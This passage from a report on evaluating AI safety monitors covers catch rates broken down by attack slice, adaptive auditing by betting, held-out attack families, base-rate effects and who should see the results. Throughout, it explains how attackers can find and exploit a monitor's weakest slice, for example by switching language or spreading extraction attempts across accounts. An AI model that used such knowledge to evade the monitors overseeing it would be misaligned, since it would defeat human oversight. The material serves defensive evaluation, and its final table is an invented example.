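If attempts are independent, an attacker can expect to make 1/d_i attempts in slice i, up to and including the first one the monitor catches. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of this number averaged over the slices. For the original monitor, the expected number of attempts is 1.01 in A, 1.11 in B and 10 in C. The average is 4.04, so the harmonic mean is 1/4.04, or 24.8%.

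All of these summaries depend on where the tester draws the boundaries between slices. Splitting A into three equal slices would raise the original monitor's equal-weight average from 66.3% to 79.4%. Merging B and C would give the rival a catch rate of 91.6% on the combined slice, enough to meet the floor.

The choice of slices can affect published rankings. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) rank 35 guards in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of benchmarks, which falls between the equal-weight and harmonic means. Their own guard came third, but it came fifth without the three groups that they wrote themselves and used during development. Seven of the 19 groups contain no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

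The floor is the most useful of the four summaries when attackers can switch slices, because high catch rates elsewhere can't make up for a weak slice. It is best reported with the pooled rate, which better describes performance against attackers who don't adapt. With a floor, a tiny difference can decide whether a monitor passes, the same drawback that led Kramár and colleagues to drop hard limits.

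### Choosing slices after seeing the results

A tester who searches the results for weak slices will usually find one that looks weak, even if none is, because at least one of many small slices will often have a low catch rate by chance. If the tester keeps slicing by new traits, an apparent weakness becomes almost certain. A company can also hide a real weakness by redrawing the boundaries until the weak slice is merged into a larger one.

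The simplest safeguard is to fix the list of slices before running the test. Shire and Kim also published digital fingerprints of their test files, so that anyone can detect a later change. But a fixed list prevents testers from following up on surprises. They can instead explore half of the data freely and use the other half only to check what they found, though this leaves fewer attacks for each purpose.

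### Auditing by betting

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) propose a method that lets auditors choose slices as they go and stop whenever they like. With ordinary statistics, someone who keeps checking the p-value after each new result will eventually get a significant one, even if nothing is wrong.

For a monitor, the method tests the claim that every slice above a certain size has a catch rate of at least q. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against this claim. For each bet, the auditor picks a slice they suspect has a catch rate below q, draws a random attack from it and checks whether the monitor catches the attack.

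Suppose q is 90% and the auditor bets that the true rate is 60%. Each result multiplies the money by its probability under the auditor's guess, divided by its probability at q. A catch multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and a miss by 0.4/0.1, or 4. If the catch rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1

so the bet is fair, and if the catch rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. No way of choosing slices can make such bets profitable on average unless some slice has a catch rate below 90%.

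The auditor rejects the claim when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false accusation, so a 5% risk means stopping at $20. If every slice meets the standard, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how the auditor chooses slices or when the auditor stops. Three misses in a row on slice C of the original invented monitor would be enough to reject the claim, since they turn $1 into $64. With a slice whose true catch rate is 60%, it would take about a dozen attacks.

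Passing a monitor takes longer. The auditor first decides how many attacks, m, to allow for finding a weak slice. From the mth attack onwards, the auditor places a second set of bets, against the claim that their method has found one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no statistical test with these guarantees can reliably declare a pass any earlier. If the auditor places these bets on a catch rate of 97%, reaching $20 takes 40 catches in a row, and each miss adds about 16 more. If m is 50, a pass therefore takes at least 89 attacks.

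In simulations based on science questions, an auditor who knew which group was weak needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it. The researchers also audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. Its output matched human labels 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the inaccurate ones.

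A pass means little if the auditor is bad at finding weak slices. In the simulations, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a weak slice. An auditor can show that no weak slice exists only if they would be certain to find any that did eventually, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

The method can show that a weak slice exists, but it can't identify the slice or measure its catch rate, so the auditor still needs new attacks to do that. It also covers only slices above a chosen size, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments, so slice C, at 2% of attacks, would be too small. An auditor could get around this size limit by drawing attacks from a set with equal numbers from every known family.

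### Leaving one attack family out

A developer can estimate how well a monitor will catch a new kind of attack by removing one attack family from the training data, along with any reworded copies, then retraining the monitor and testing it on that family. Repeating this for each family gives the catch rate for each one when the monitor hasn't trained on it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out whole datasets rather than attack families. A probe's AUROC was 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can score well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

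On each of the six datasets that contain only attacks, the probe caught between 42.8% and 98.9% of the attacks when it hadn't trained on that dataset. Its average accuracy over all 17 datasets doesn't show this spread, whether the datasets are weighted by size (81.8%) or equally (80.6%). These two averages can be close even when a monitor performs much better on some datasets than on others.

Some monitors do well on unseen families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. With each of four attack families left out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. It looks for chains of related queries within a session, a pattern the four families probably share. An attack without that pattern, such as one spread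 over several accounts, would be a harder test, but the study excludes it.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows why catch rates should be reported for each attack family. The guard caught all 60 attacks from one unseen family and all 100 from another, but none of the 60 from a third, so the pooled rate of 73% doesn't describe any of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught every attack and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts, which means the guard missed the third family because the original threshold was too high. An operator should still test the new threshold on fresh attacks and real users' prompts before relying on it.

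### Unequal rates without a faulty monitor

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that breakdowns can mislead even when the data are plentiful and representative, because when groups differ, the best possible model will generally perform better on some than on others.

For example, suppose some requests are obviously harmful, while others are ambiguous and are harmful a quarter of the time. The best monitor available flags only the obvious ones. In a slice with 45 obvious attacks and 20 ambiguous requests, five of them harmful, the monitor catches 45 of 50 attacks, or 90%. In a slice with 20 obvious attacks and 80 ambiguous requests, 20 of them harmful, it catches 20 of 40, or 50%. The monitor uses the text equally well in both slices.

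This is a strong objection to treating every gap as evidence of a badly made monitor, but a weaker one to reporting the gap, because an attacker benefits from a 50% catch rate whatever the cause. The cause still affects the remedy. If the text itself is ambiguous, more training won't help much, and the developer needs other information, such as who is asking.

Differences in base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful, can also make F1 scores vary widely between slices, even if the monitor works equally well on all of them. A monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.92 if half the inputs are harmful, but 0.63 if only 5% are. Reporting catch rates and false alarm rates separately avoids this problem.

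Base rates can also affect which prompts a monitor flags. Suppose that one in 100 English prompts is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 Igbo prompts, and that a suspicious phrase is 1,000 times as common in attacks as in harmless prompts. A prompt with that phrase is an attack about 91% of the time in English but only 9% of the time in Igbo. A monitor that flagged anything more likely than not to be an attack would flag the English prompt and pass the Igbo one. That is the most accurate policy for ordinary traffic, but it gives attackers a reason to switch to Igbo.

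Selection bias can hide a gap completely. If a company builds its test set from attacks that its current monitor flagged, that monitor will catch 100% of them in every slice, even if it misses most real attacks in one slice. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the data are unrepresentative, neither breakdowns nor more sophisticated tests can be trusted without explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

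For representative data, they suggest a kind of standardisation that reweights the whole population to match a group on some other trait before comparing the two. If attacks in Igbo were unusually long, for example, a tester could compare them with all attacks, reweighted to have the same mix of lengths. If the gap in catch rates disappeared, length would explain it. But this wouldn't show whether long attacks are inherently harder to catch or the monitor handles them badly.

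### Who should see the results

Attackers can use a detailed public breakdown to choose the type of attack that the monitor is most likely to miss. For research on detectors, Fomin concludes that defenders still gain far more than attackers do, partly because attackers already get past detectors in practice. This is a judgment, not a measured result. Fomin's datasets were also already public, while a company's results for a monitor in use are more sensitive.

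How much a table helps an attacker depends on how hard it is to find the weak slice without one. With the original invented monitor, an attacker who tries all three slices gets something through 91% of the time, so knowing about C adds little. But if one block ends the attempt, an attacker who picks a slice at random succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 90% for one who knows about C. Publishing the table therefore does the most harm when bans work well and the weak slice has not been fixed.

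Companies could manage this risk by giving only independent auditors the full table, the raw counts and the rules for assigning attacks to slices. The public would see the traits tested, the number of slices, the pooled catch rate and a floor for the slices' catch rates. Companies could publish the full results after fixing the weak slices or retiring the monitor. They could publish false alarm rates for every slice straight away, since these help people whose harmless work the monitor blocks and are probably much less useful to attackers.

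For the floor, a company can compute a confidence interval for each slice's catch rate and report the smallest lower bound. It doesn't need to correct for the number of slices, because the floor can be too high only if the lower bound for the weakest slice is also too high, which is unlikely. But this guarantee fails if the company drops or merges slices after seeing the results, so an auditor should confirm the list of slices.

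Attackers can still infer from a low floor that a weak slice exists, and the public has to trust the auditor about the rest. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to notice mistakes. These are reasons to set a deadline for publishing the full table, whether or not the company has finished its repairs by then.

The table below is an invented example of what an auditor might receive. All rows use the same threshold, and the harmless inputs match the attacks in language, length or format. The lowest lower bound in any row is 64%, so the company would tell the public that the monitor catches at least 64% of attacks in every slice tested.

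| Slice | Attacks | Catch rate (95% interval) | False alarm rate | Fixed or adaptive attacks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English prompts | 400 | 97% (95–98) | 0.8% of 1,000 | Fixed | November 2026 |
| Igbo prompts, checked by native speakers | 200 | 82% (76–87) | 1.4% of 500 | Fixed | November 2026 |
| Very long inputs | 200 | 89% (84–93) | 2.0% of 500 | Fixed | October 2026 |
| Attack family left out of training | 150 | 78% (71–84) | 6.0% of 500 look-alikes | Fixed | November 2026 |
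| Conversations over several turns | 150 | 72% (64–79) | 1.2% of 500 | Adaptive, 40 hours of testing | November 2026 |
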